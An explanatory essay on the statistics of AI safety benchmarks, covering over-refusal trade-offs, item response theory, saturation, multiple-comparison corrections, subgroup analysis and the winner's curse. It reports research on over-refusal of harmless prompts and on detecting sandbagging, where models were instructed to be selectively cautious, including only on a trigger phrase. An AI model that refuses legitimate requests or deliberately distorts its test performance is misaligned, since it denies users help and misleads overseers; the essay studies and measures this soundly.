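The published score rises by 3.15 points, from 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 80 = 89.5 to 0.7 × 98.5 + 0.3 × 79 = 92.65. The change in the mix of prompts added 3.9 points, and the model's own decline subtracted 0.75. The old model would have scored 93.3 on the revised test, which is higher than the new model's score.

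This is *Simpson's paradox*, in which one option is better in every group and worse overall. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), the statistician Colin Blyth named it in 1972 after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951. A significance test does not protect against it. With 1,000 prompts in each version, the unpaired test would give this false gain a p-value of about 0.01.

The remedy is to run both models on the same version of the test, or to recalculate both scores with one fixed set of weights. OpenAI reports new scores for older models beside Astra's, which solves most of the problem. But those scores come from the latest versions of the older models, so the baseline may not be the model OpenAI originally launched. Even on a shared test, the mix can differ if the judge fails to label some responses and the evaluator drops them, because each model may then be scored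 on a different set of prompts.

Revising a benchmark changes a model's overall score more when the model's performance is uneven across subject areas. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined 19 benchmarks and pruned the overrepresented subject areas in each. Overall scores shifted substantially where performance varied a lot between areas and stayed fairly stable elsewhere.

The paradox is harder to dismiss when the weights come from real traffic. If users start sending more easy requests, they will encounter fewer failures, but the developer can't credit the new model with that improvement.

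### Refusing more of everything

A model can reduce its failures on harmful requests by getting better at telling them apart from harmless ones, or by refusing more of both. A benchmark of only harmful requests can't show which of these happened.

Suppose an update makes a model refuse a third of everything it used to answer. Its failure rate on harmful requests falls from 3% to 2%, but if it previously refused 5% of harmless requests, it now refuses about 37% of them (5% + 95%/3).

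Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, measures both sides. It pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless one on a similar topic. Three judges answer between four and seven yes-or-no questions about each response to an adversarial prompt, and the risk score is the average percentage of questions on which most judges say yes. These results are for older models:

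| Model | Risk score (lower is better) | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13.0 | 21.1% |
| o3 | 16.0 | 7.4% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 24.8 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.4 | 0.5% |

Scale AI ranks the models by risk score and puts the refusal rate in parentheses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 3-point lead over o3 could be due to chance, since the two scores have margins of error of ±2.3 and ±2.7. But Claude refused about 105 harmless prompts and o3 refused 37, a difference far too large to be due to chance.

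An average over harmful and harmless prompts can still mislead if one kind greatly outnumbers the other. Only 250 of the 2,250 prompts in WildJailbreak, another safety benchmark, are harmless, so a model that refused every request would score 89%. *BenchMIRT* (2026), a method from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2 for analysing benchmarks prompt by prompt, found that WildJailbreak's harmful prompts mainly reflected safety, while the harmless ones were more closely associated with general reasoning.

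Evaluators should therefore report the two rates side by side. A model makes a *Pareto improvement* over another if it does better on one rate and no worse on the other. OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and says Astra made a Pareto improvement over GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5.

A developer can reasonably accept some extra refusals where the potential harm is severe. For example, OpenAI saw that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol had become less resistant to attack and adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Whether the extra refusals are worthwhile depends on how many legitimate requests the model also refuses.

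### How many things do safety benchmarks measure?

If models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at answering harmless ones, an average over many safety benchmarks may combine several different traits. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

*Item response theory* comes from human testing, including the admission exams for American graduate schools. It estimates an ability for each test-taker, and a difficulty and a discrimination for each question. Here the test-takers are models, and "ability" means the tendency to give the response that a benchmark rewards. If θ is the model's ability, b the prompt's difficulty and a its discrimination, the chance of passing is

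1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A model has a 50% chance of passing a prompt when its ability equals the prompt's difficulty. Discrimination determines how sharply that chance changes with ability around that point. For a prompt of difficulty 0 and discrimination 2, a model with ability −1 passes 12% of the time and one with ability 1 passes 88% of the time. With a discrimination of 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the prompt distinguishes much less well between the two models.

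The data contain one response per prompt from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. AdvBench, HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, Do-Not-Answer and AHB reward refusing harmful requests. OR-Bench-Hard rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, TruthfulQA rewards true answers, and Health-ORSC covers health requests where the harm depends on context. Removing unanswered prompts and those on which every model got the same label left 5,067. Nearly all the prompts therefore separated at least some models, but their discrimination (how sharply they separated models) varied roughly tenfold within each benchmark.

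For the 134 models with complete scores, the researchers estimated each model's ability on each benchmark and looked for a smaller number of traits that would account for the differences. One trait explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three traits refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but these names are their own interpretation, which they say needs further validation. Some statistical criteria supported two traits and others three, so the firm conclusion is that there are at least two.

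HarmBench and SORRY-Bench ranked the models nearly the same way, with a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (−0.67 to −0.77), so models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. In an unweighted average of all three, strictness raises two scores and lowers only one. A developer could therefore raise the average by making the model stricter, even though it would refuse more legitimate requests.

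An overall score can also mix safety with reasoning ability. In Ai2's study of 100 models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety. Scores on WMDP, which are higher when a model lacks dangerous knowledge, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. A more capable model will therefore tend to gain on BBQ and lose on WMDP even if its behaviour is no safer. The models were all released by March 2025, so newer ones may show a different pattern.

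### Shorter tests and suspicious patterns

Some prompts distinguish between models much better than others, so a well-chosen few can stand in for the whole set. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-prompt test for each of the three traits, using under 2% of the suite in total. On models left out of the selection, the typical errors were 0.047 for refusal strictness, 0.041 for truthfulness and 0.065 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 prompts gave errors of 0.062, 0.048 and 0.067, so careful selection reduced the error by about a quarter for refusal strictness but hardly at all for contextual harm.

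The researchers' blog post, also called *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gives these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation, which seems too low. Errors that small would leave the ranking of models almost unchanged, but the short tests' rankings correlated at only 0.83 to 0.94 with those from the full tests. Errors of about 5 percentage points would fit those correlations better. Tests this short are useful for frequent checks during development, but they are too imprecise to confirm a two-point gain.

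The team also tried an adaptive test, which chooses each prompt using the model's earlier responses. With about ten prompts, it estimated scores on three of the eight benchmarks with 18 to 34% less error than ten random prompts did. By 50 prompts, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight.

The same statistics can expose *sandbagging*, which is deliberately distorting performance on a test. A model that fails easy prompts and passes hard ones has an improbable pattern of results, even if its total looks normal. The researchers instructed models to be as cautious as possible during a test of 196 prompts, and set the detection threshold to flag 10% of 171 ordinary models.

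| Where the model was extra cautious | Runs flagged |
|---|---|
| Only in its weakest category of harm | 28 of 31 (90%) |
| Only when a trigger phrase appeared | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| On every prompt | 11 of 31 (35%) |

The samples are small, and the Wilson interval for the first result runs from 75% to 97%. The false-alarm rate is also high for routine use. If 5 of 100 models were selectively cautious, the alarm would flag nearly all of them and about 10 of the other 95, so about two-thirds of the flags would be false.

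Uniform caution is harder to detect because it resembles the behaviour of a safer model. A second check, which compares a model's ability with its own past record, flagged 84% of those runs. This check works for a model that should not have changed, but a new model has no past record, and a real safety gain would also raise its ability above its predecessor's. The researchers also warn that models trained to deceive may be harder to catch than models following an instruction.

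### When nearly every model passes

As models improve, a benchmark can become *saturated*, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. Any remaining differences depend on a handful of prompts. Suppose the old model fails 5 prompts out of 1,000. Even if the new model fails none, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so no new model can show a significant gain on this benchmark at the usual 0.05 level, however safe it is.

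Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks. Of these, 14 were in the very high group, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the standard error of that gap:

saturation = e^(−R²), where R = gap / standard error.

Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of prompts, rather than the number itself, to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If the top five models on a 1,000-prompt test score between 98% and 99%, the index is about 0.90, but it would be 0.03 with the actual number of prompts. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to actual numbers, only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation group, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The finding that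 nearly half are saturated is therefore less secure than the ranking of benchmarks by saturation.

OpenAI's standard test of requests for disallowed content became saturated. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the new agent scored 1.000 in six of the test's eight categories, and 0.996 and 0.988 in the other two. OpenAI said the results no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes, and said it would soon stop publishing the test. The replacement used harder, multi-turn conversations modelled on real use.

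On the old test, which was saturated, OpenAI judged the agent to be on a par with its earlier model o3. On the new test, the agent scored higher than o3 in all 11 categories, with scores from 80.3% to 98.9%. Its unweighted average across the categories was 90.0%, compared with 82.3% for o3, a difference that the old test had barely shown.

A test that replaces a saturated one is biased against existing models if its builders look for prompts that those models fail. The test then covers the old models' weak spots but not the new model's. OpenAI says it expects lower scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on one of Astra's tests of resistance to attack because the prompts were designed to defeat earlier models. Part of the gain on such a test comes from how the builders chose the prompts. A fairer comparison would add prompts that the new model fails, found with equal effort.

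The replacement test can also saturate quickly. With Astra, the share of indirect prompt injections that OpenAI's models resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so its successor can gain at most 0.21 points. OpenAI has already dropped two older prompt-injection tests because recent models saturated them.

A saturated test may still be worth running privately because it can reveal a decline, even though it can't show further progress. If the old model passed all 1,000 prompts, six failures by the new one would be a statistically significant regression.

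## When is a change in one subgroup accepted as real?

When OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra forbidden requests that combined text and images, Astra generally did better than GPT-5.6 Sol but scored lower in the hate category. In the system card, OpenAI addresses the decline only by stating that "the regression on hate is not statistically significant".

Readers can check only part of this claim. The two scores show how large the decline was, but OpenAI's description of the test gives neither the number of prompts nor the type of significance test, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the p-value. Readers can still work out what such a statement implies. In an unpaired test, a change in the failure rate from p₁ to p₂ becomes significant when the number of prompts per model exceeds about

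3.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)².

Suppose the score in one category falls from 98% to 96%. The category needs about 560 prompts for that fall to be statistically significant. If a developer reports that such a fall is not significant, the category probably has fewer prompts, and a test that small would miss a real two-point decline at least half the time.

OpenAI uses the same wording about the smaller models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example when Sol's score fell on extremism and Luna's fell on self-harm among users under 18. It is less consistent about gains, reporting that Astra improved in all six under-18 categories without saying which gains are significant.

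Together, the six gains are fairly good evidence of an improvement somewhere, even if no single category could show it. If nothing had changed and the categories were independent, each score would be equally likely to rise or fall, and all six would move in the same direction only 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 3% of the time. Luna improved in five of the six, which is weaker evidence, because at least five would move in the same direction 22% of the time by chance.

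### When a perfect result isn't significant

On a saturated benchmark, even a perfect new model may not produce a statistically significant gain. In a small category, the same can happen even when the old model's failure rate is much higher. If the old model fails five of 100 prompts and the new model fails none, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.0625, and an exact unpaired test gives 0.059.

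Under the McNemar test, a new model's gain can be significant only if the old model failed at least six prompts. Six failures is a failure rate of 12% in a category of 50 prompts, 6% in one of 100 and 1% in one of 600. If the old model fails 3% of prompts, the category needs about 200 prompts for even a perfect successor to show a significant gain.

Regressions can go unnoticed for the same reason. The hate scores in OpenAI's August table are 1.000, 0.982 and 0.965, which could come from zero, one and two failures in as few as 57 prompts. With 57 prompts, a model could go from no failures to five, lowering its score from 1.000 to 0.912, and the developer could truthfully say the regression was not statistically significant.

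With so few failures, a person can read all of them. Five mildly rude replies and five detailed endorsements of violence give the same p-value, but they should not lead to the same decision.

### Twelve chances of a false alarm

Testing many categories creates the opposite problem. For an unchanged model and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm in 12 independent categories is

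1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

About half of these false alarms look like regressions, so the chance of at least one false regression is 1 − 0.975¹², or 26%. (The chance is lower for exact tests on very small categories, where significance may be out of reach.)

A multiple-comparison correction makes the threshold stricter to allow for this. The simplest is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 12 categories, each p-value must be below 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042. The chance of any false alarm across the 12 tests is then at most 5%, whether or not the categories are independent. But the old model would now have to fail nine prompts, instead of six, for a perfect new model to show a significant gain.

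*Holm's method* gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and accepts every result that Bonferroni accepts, and sometimes more. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with 0.05 / 12, the next with 0.05 / 11, and so on, and accepts results until a p-value is above its threshold. Bonferroni's only advantage is that it is simpler.

Another approach allows some false alarms but limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the average proportion of false alarms among the accepted results. To apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit, the evaluator compares the smallest p-value with 1 × 0.05 / 12, the second smallest with 2 × 0.05 / 12, and so on. The evaluator then finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. This keeps the false discovery rate within the limit if the tests are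 independent or positively related in certain ways.

The methods can give quite different answers. Suppose these are the five smallest p-values from 12 categories, and the other seven are above 0.05:

| p-value (invented) | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 |
| 0.0043 | 0.0042 | 0.0045 | 0.0083 |
| 0.0110 | 0.0042 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
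| 0.0160 | 0.0042 | 0.0056 | 0.0167 |
| 0.0400 | 0.0042 | 0.0063 | 0.0208 |
| Results accepted | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Without any correction, the evaluator would accept all five.

### A study with 33 tests

Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, tested whether models that can read images become less likely to refuse harmful requests when they have tools, such as zooming in or running code. They gave 11 models the 7,937 requests from three benchmarks, once with tools and once without. On average, the rate of failing to refuse was 5.7 points higher with tools.

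The researchers ran a McNemar test for each model on each benchmark, which makes 33 tests. All 33 p-values were below 0.05, and the paper mentions no correction. The Bonferroni threshold would be 0.05 / 33 = 0.0015, and three results miss it:

- Kimi-K2.5 on the benchmark VLSBench, with a p-value of 0.038
- Gemini 3.1 Pro on VLSBench, with 0.003
- GPT-5.4 on the benchmark MM-SafetyBench, with 0.002.

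Holm's method keeps all 33 because its thresholds rise to 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05 for these three. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure also keeps all 33.

Whether a correction for multiple tests is needed depends on the claim. Takehi and colleagues say that tool use made every model less safe on every benchmark. This claim needs no correction because it requires a significant result for all 33 pairs of model and benchmark. If it is false, at least one pair has no real drop in safety, and that pair has at most a 5% chance of producing a significant result anyway. A correction matters when picking out one result from the 33, such as the one for Kimi-K2.5.

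The paper's results for Qwen3.5 on MM-SafetyBench are inconsistent, which no correction would fix. In the main results, the failure rate rises from 41.1% to 41.5%, or by about seven of the 1,680 requests. But the McNemar test for the same comparison uses 191 requests that changed from refusal to failure and 121 that changed from failure to refusal, a net increase of 70 failures. With 312 changed requests, a net increase of seven would give a p-value of about 0.7. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which could arise if the two calculations used different sets of responses.

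The general finding is still credible, because the failure rate rose in all 33 comparisons in both sets of results. But the comparisons all used the same judge, GPT-5.2, so they aren't 33 independent confirmations. Models with tools often began their answers by describing the image, even when they went on to refuse. If those descriptions led the judge to misgrade responses, every comparison could have been affected. Human reviewers agreed with the judge on 97 of 100 responses, so a large error of this kind is unlikely, but a check of that size could miss an error of a few percentage points.

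### Why regressions need a looser threshold

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes it less likely that a developer will report a chance result as a gain, but it also makes real regressions easier for an evaluator to miss.

Suppose an update raises the failure rate in one category from 3% to 8%, and the evaluator runs 300 fresh prompts on each model. An unpaired test at the 0.05 level detects this increase about 77% of the time. A Bonferroni correction lowers the detection rate to 43% for 12 categories and 27% for 50. A developer could therefore make a regression harder to detect by adding categories to the test.

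A better approach is to screen for regressions with a loose threshold and then retest the flagged categories on fresh prompts. If the evaluator flags any increase with a one-sided p-value below 0.20, 12 unchanged categories will produce 2.4 flags on average. Retesting these at a one-sided level of 0.05 leaves an average of 0.12 false alarms per release. The retest should use more prompts than the first test, since a real regression has to show up in both. Evaluators can also screen by controlling the false discovery rate. Setting it at 20% means that, on average, up to a fifth of the investigations will find nothing.

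The strict standard is still appropriate for gains, unless the developer named the category before the test. For example, if the developer announced beforehand that self-harm was the only category the update was meant to improve, only one test is needed.

### Significant in one category but not in another

OpenAI gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests of resistance to a fixed set of known attacks, so readers can compare changes across categories. Each score is the share of adversarial prompts for which the model refused to give unsafe help. Dividing an interval's width by 3.92 gives the score's standard error, which is enough for an unpaired test of each change if the prompts are independent.

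| Category | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | Change in points | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 11.5% | 5.8% | −5.7 | 2.0 | 0.005 |
| Biology, severe | 12.1% | 10.3% | −1.8 | 2.3 | 0.44 |
| Violence, moderate | 22.3% | 21.6% | −0.7 | 3.0 | 0.81 |
| Violence, severe | 38.0% | 48.3% | +10.3 | 3.6 | 0.004 |
| Cybersecurity | 57.0% | 59.0% | +2.0 | 3.7 | 0.59 |

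These scores are low because the attacks were designed to defeat earlier models. Astra scored between 91.5% and 98.3% on the same five categories.

The unweighted average rose from 28.2% to 29.0%, which is well within the range expected from noise. But the severe violence score rose ten points and the high-risk biology score fell nearly six, both with p-values below 0.01, the Bonferroni threshold for five tests.

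The data in the table don't support the conclusion that Sol got worse on high-risk biology but not on severe biology. The two changes differ by 3.9 points, with a standard error of √(2.0² + 2.3²) = 3.1, which gives a p-value of about 0.2. The decline may well have been the same in both categories. *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* (Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern, 2006) describes the mistake of inferring that two changes differ because only one of them is significant.

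An *interaction test* avoids the mistake by testing the difference between the two changes directly. For severe violence and high-risk biology, the difference is 16.0 points with a standard error of 4.1, and the p-value is about 0.0001. But these two subgroups have the most extreme changes in the table, so choosing them after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence.

A fairer test is *Cochran's Q*, which checks whether all five changes could be equal. It divides each change's distance from their average by that change's standard error, squares the results and adds them up. The average gives more weight to the more precise changes. The total here is 15.9. If the true changes were equal, the total would average 4 and would reach 15.9 only about 0.3% of the time. The changes therefore seem to differ between categories, unless the prompts come in families of related prompts that make the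 published intervals too narrow.

Interaction tests need much more data than tests of the overall change. Suppose the overall change has a standard error of 1 point, and the evaluator splits the prompts into two equal halves. The change in each half has a standard error of √2 ≈ 1.41 points, and the difference between the two changes has a standard error of √(1.41² + 1.41²) ≈ 2 points. Reducing that to 1 point takes four times as many prompts.

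That figure applies when the difference between the halves is as large as the overall change. If the difference is half as large, the test needs 16 times as many prompts. Small subgroups also require more data. Comparing a category that has a tenth of the prompts with all the others takes 1/0.1 + 1/0.9, or about 11 times the data needed to estimate the overall change with the same precision. An evaluator who designed a test just large enough to detect the overall gain should therefore expect it to provide little evidence about whether the categories gained equally.

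### Why the worst category often improves on its own

The lowest-scoring category attracts the most attention, but its score is usually low partly by chance. Among 12 equally safe and equally large categories, the lowest score will be about 1.6 standard errors below the true score on average. With 100 prompts per category and a true score of 95%, the lowest score will average about 91%.

Suppose the developer retrains the model on that category and tests it again with fresh prompts. Even if the retraining did nothing, the score will return to about 95% on average, which looks like a four-point gain. The developer can avoid mistaking this for a real gain by running the old model on the fresh prompts too, so that neither score is lowered by the bad luck that drew attention to the category.

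### Borrowing data from other categories

Shrinkage reduces this kind of error by pulling each measured score towards the average of all the groups. How far it pulls depends on the noise in the group's score and on how much the groups' true scores vary. If the spread of true scores is τ and the group's standard error is s, the group's own result gets a weight of

τ² / (τ² + s²).

Suppose one group scores 90% with a standard error of 3 points, the overall score is 95%, and the true scores have a spread of 2 points. The group's own result gets a weight of 4 / (4 + 9) = 0.31. The estimate is

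95% − 0.31 × 5 = 93.5%.

A larger group with a standard error of 1 point would get a weight of 0.8 and an estimate of 91%. The same observed score is therefore stronger evidence of a problem when it comes from more prompts.

Evaluators have to estimate the spread from the scores. In this example, if every group had a standard error of 3 points and the observed scores had a variance of 13, subtracting the sampling variance of 9 (3 squared) would leave 4, the square of the 2-point spread. With only a few groups, this estimate is unreliable and can even be zero, in which case every group's estimated score is the overall average.

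The same method works for changes. For the five categories in OpenAI's table, the estimated spread of the true changes is about 4.8 points. Shrinkage reduces the gain on severe violence from 10.3 points to about 6.7. It reduces the loss on high-risk biology less, from 5.7 points to about 4.8, because that result is more precise.

A *hierarchical model* estimates the groups' scores, their spread and the overall average together, so the intervals also include the uncertainty about the spread. *HiBayES* (2025), a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, fits Bayesian hierarchical models to AI evaluations. It is meant particularly for tests with little data, including some with fewer than 20 results.

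The main objection to shrinkage is that it can hide a group that is much worse off. Suppose a group's true score is 88% and the other figures stay the same. The estimate will average about 92.8%, nearly five points too high. If the developer investigates only estimates below 90%, the group's measured score would have to fall below about 79% to trigger an investigation.

Shrinkage makes this error because it assumes that such groups are rare. When they are, the typical error across all groups falls, in the example from 3 points to about 1.7. But a smaller typical error doesn't help the people in the exceptional group, and finding exceptional groups is often the purpose of a safety test. It therefore makes sense to use the shrunken estimates to rank groups and forecast their scores on the next test, and to base alarms on the original scores and their intervals.

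### Groups defined by several characteristics

Sample sizes fall quickly when an evaluator combines characteristics. A test with five languages and four age groups has 20 combinations, so 500 prompts leave only 25 for each.

One solution is to assume that the characteristics have separate effects that add up. The evaluator then estimates eight numbers instead of 20: a baseline, four differences between languages and three between age groups. If the combinations are equally large and equally noisy, the average variance of their estimates falls to 8/20 of what it was, and the typical standard error falls by about 37%. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy et al., 2024) develops this approach and also tests whether the simpler structure fits the data.

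That check matters because a problem may exist only in a combination. In this invented example, each combination has the same number of prompts:

| Failure rate | Younger users | Older users | Both ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Second language | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| Both languages | 6% | 6% | 6% |

A report on age alone or language alone would show no difference, and a regression that only adds the two effects would estimate 6% for every combination. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) uses the established term *fairness gerrymandering* for cases like this, where a model looks fair on each characteristic but not on their combinations.

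To find such a case, the evaluator has to allow for interactions, for which there is the least data. For the few combinations that matter most, writing more prompts is probably better than using a more elaborate model.

### Groups too small to report

Some rules let auditors leave small groups out of the comparison. New York City requires bias audits of the automated hiring tools employers use. For each category of sex, race and ethnicity, the auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is the category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category. Under the city's 2023 rules, the auditor may omit the impact ratio for a category with less than 2% of the data. The published summary must still give the reason for the omission, the number of applicants in the category and their selection or scoring rate.

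A percentage is a poor criterion for this purpose because precision depends on the number of people, not their share of the data. In an audit of 50,000 applicants, a category of 900 people would fall below the 2% minimum, so the auditor could omit it, even though a selection rate near 50% would have a margin of error of only about ±3 points. In an audit of 300, a category of six people would meet the minimum. If none of the six were selected, the true selection rate could still be as high as 39%, by the same one-sided calculation as the rule of three.

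A minimum number of people or prompts would be better, and a maximum width for the confidence interval better still. But any rule that excludes groups may keep the smallest ones out of every report, however badly a system performs for them. Publishing the count and the interval for every group avoids this and still shows readers which scores are too noisy to rely on. If a count is so small that it could identify someone, the evaluator can combine groups, as long as the report lists which ones.

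### Equal scores and fair treatment

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue that a difference in a model's scores between groups of people is not reliable evidence of unfairness, nor are equal scores reliable evidence of fairness. They study models that predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient will fall ill. They show that even the best possible predictor will generally perform better on some groups than on others, because the groups' circumstances differ. More data and a better model don't remove these differences in performance.

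The reasoning carries over to safety scores. Suppose that three groups of users send different shares of ambiguous requests, which are harder to handle safely:

| Invented figures | Ambiguous requests | Failures on clear requests | Failures on ambiguous requests | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 20% | 2% | 10% | 3.6% |
| Group B | 50% | 2% | 10% | 6.0% |
| Group C | 5% | 3% | 15% | 3.6% |

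Group B has a higher failure rate than group A, even though the model handles each kind of request equally well for both groups. The model does worse for group C than for group A on both kinds of request, but the two groups have the same failure rate. With group A's mix of requests, group C's failure rate would be 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 15% = 5.4%.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a *controlled evaluation* to separate the two effects. The evaluator reweights the whole population's results to match one group's mix of cases, then compares the group's actual result with the reweighted one. A remaining gap means the mix doesn't fully explain the difference.

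They tried the method on US census data, using models that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and whether they had public health insurance. Controlling for the personal characteristics in the data explained more of the differences between racial and ethnic groups in the income task than in the insurance task. In the insurance task, knowing a person's race or ethnicity also improved predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the same characteristics were related to insurance coverage differently in different groups.

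A controlled evaluation can also hide a real problem. If the model handles ambiguous requests badly because its developer trained it on too few of them, controlling for ambiguity makes the gap between groups A and B disappear, even though group B still experiences more failures and the developer could prevent them. Pfohl and colleagues give the same warning about models that fit the data poorly. They add that if the test data systematically leave out some people or cases, both the plain and the controlled comparisons can be invalid without assumptions about what is missing.

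It is sensible to report both the plain failure rate, which shows how many failures each group experiences, and the controlled comparison, which helps locate the cause. These measurements do not determine how much inequality between groups is acceptable.

Changes in a subgroup are also hard to judge when a model is very safe, because there may be too few failures to compare. Boufaied and colleagues tested six language models on the parts of BBQ that combine race with gender and race with socioeconomic status. In BBQ's ambiguous questions, the text doesn't say which person did something, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. The models usually gave that answer, which left few other answers for calculating fairness measures and made those measures less informative.

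Such a measure can become very unstable. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 996 of 1,000 ambiguous questions, and three of the other four answers follow a stereotype while one goes against it. The ratio is 3 to 1. If the one that went against it had also followed the stereotype, the ratio would be 4 to 0, which is infinite, although only one answer in 1,000 would have changed.

BBQ's bias score for ambiguous questions limits this problem by multiplying the direction of the bias by the error rate. If all four wrong answers follow the stereotype, the direction is 1, the maximum, but the error rate is 0.4%, so the score is only 0.004. That score correctly reflects how rarely the model showed any bias, but it also makes four stereotyped answers out of four look negligible, so the evaluator should publish the counts beside it.

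On questions where the text identified the right person, the models gave enough answers to compare, and the direction of the bias depended on the groups. Boufaied and colleagues found higher accuracy on questions about race and socioeconomic status when the right answer matched a stereotype. On questions about race and gender, five of the six models were more accurate when the right answer contradicted a stereotype. A model with both biases could have an average bias score near zero because they are in opposite directions.

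## Could the gain come from choosing the best result?

Testing 12 categories creates 12 opportunities for a false gain to appear by chance. A developer creates the same problem by testing several versions of a new model and releasing the one with the best score, even if the test has no subgroups. Developers usually have several versions to choose from because training produces *checkpoints*, saved copies of the model from different stages or with different settings.

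Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true safety score of 97%, and the developer runs each on 1,000 fresh prompts and reports the best score. The standard error of each score is √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or 0.54 points. Each score has a 93.3% chance of being less than 1.5 standard errors above 97%. The chance that all ten fall below that point is 0.933¹⁰, or about one half, so the best score is at least 1.5 standard errors too high about half the time. On average, it is 1.54 standard errors, or 0.83 points, too high, so the developer will typically report about 97.8% for a model whose true score is 97%.

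Statisticians call this the *winner's curse*. The name comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize.

| Equally good checkpoints tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | In points, on 1,000 prompts | Chance that an ordinary 95% interval misses the true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 | 12% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 | 22% |
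| 20 | 1.87 | 1.0 | 40% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.2 | 72% |

The ordinary interval is wrong because its formula doesn't account for the number of checkpoints. The whole interval lies above the true score whenever the chosen checkpoint's measured score is more than 1.96 standard errors too high. This happens 2.5% of the time with a single checkpoint, but 1 − 0.975¹⁰ = 22% of the time with the best of ten. Significance tests have the same fault. If the old model's true score is also 97%, an unpaired test will show the best of ten as significantly safer about 14% of the time, instead of 2.5%.

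Running every checkpoint on the same prompts reduces the excess from choosing the best result, because an easy set of prompts raises all their scores equally. If the checkpoints' results have correlation ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.55 would cut it from 0.83 points to 0.56.

Part of the winner's lead is real if the checkpoints differ in safety. If their true scores also have a spread of 0.54 points, the best of ten will score about 1.18 points above the average checkpoint, and half of that lead will remain on new prompts. Choosing the best-scoring checkpoint is therefore sensible, but reporting the score used to choose it as if it were a fresh measurement overstates the gain.

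### How large is the effect on real benchmarks?

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the winner's curse on 14 language-model benchmarks. One was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks and had 173 entries when they analysed it. The top two entries had both scored 79.2%, and the researchers attribute 0.9 points of that to selection. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points.

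Across the 14 benchmarks, the estimated gain from choosing the best result ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded 1 point on seven. The two largest estimates came from benchmarks with only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimate of 0.9 points is about half a standard error, far less than the best of 173 equally good models would gain by luck. Most entries were probably too weak to win by luck, and the strong ones tend to solve the same tasks.

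To make these estimates, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew a smaller random set of tasks and ranked the models again on it. They recorded how far each new winner's score exceeded its score on the full test, then scaled the average down, since smaller sets are noisier. They checked the method by ranking models on half of the tasks and rescoring the winner on the other half. The correction cut the average gap between the two scores from 2.38 points to 0.73. They warn that the method can overcorrect when the real differences between models are about as large as the noise.

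These are capability benchmarks, but the arithmetic is the same for a safety score. The correction needs task-by-task results for every candidate model, which only the developer has when the other candidates are unreleased checkpoints.

### Where choices enter a safety report

The checkpoint is only one of the choices behind a published gain:

- A team may try several judges, and Larsen's two judges differed by more than six points on the same responses.
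- It may drop prompts that it considers faulty.
- It can run the test at several levels of reasoning effort and report one.
- It chooses which older model to compare with, and a weak one makes the gain look larger.
- It decides which benchmarks and subgroups appear in the report.

The choices multiply. Five checkpoints, two judges and two effort settings give 20 possible results, although they will be strongly correlated.

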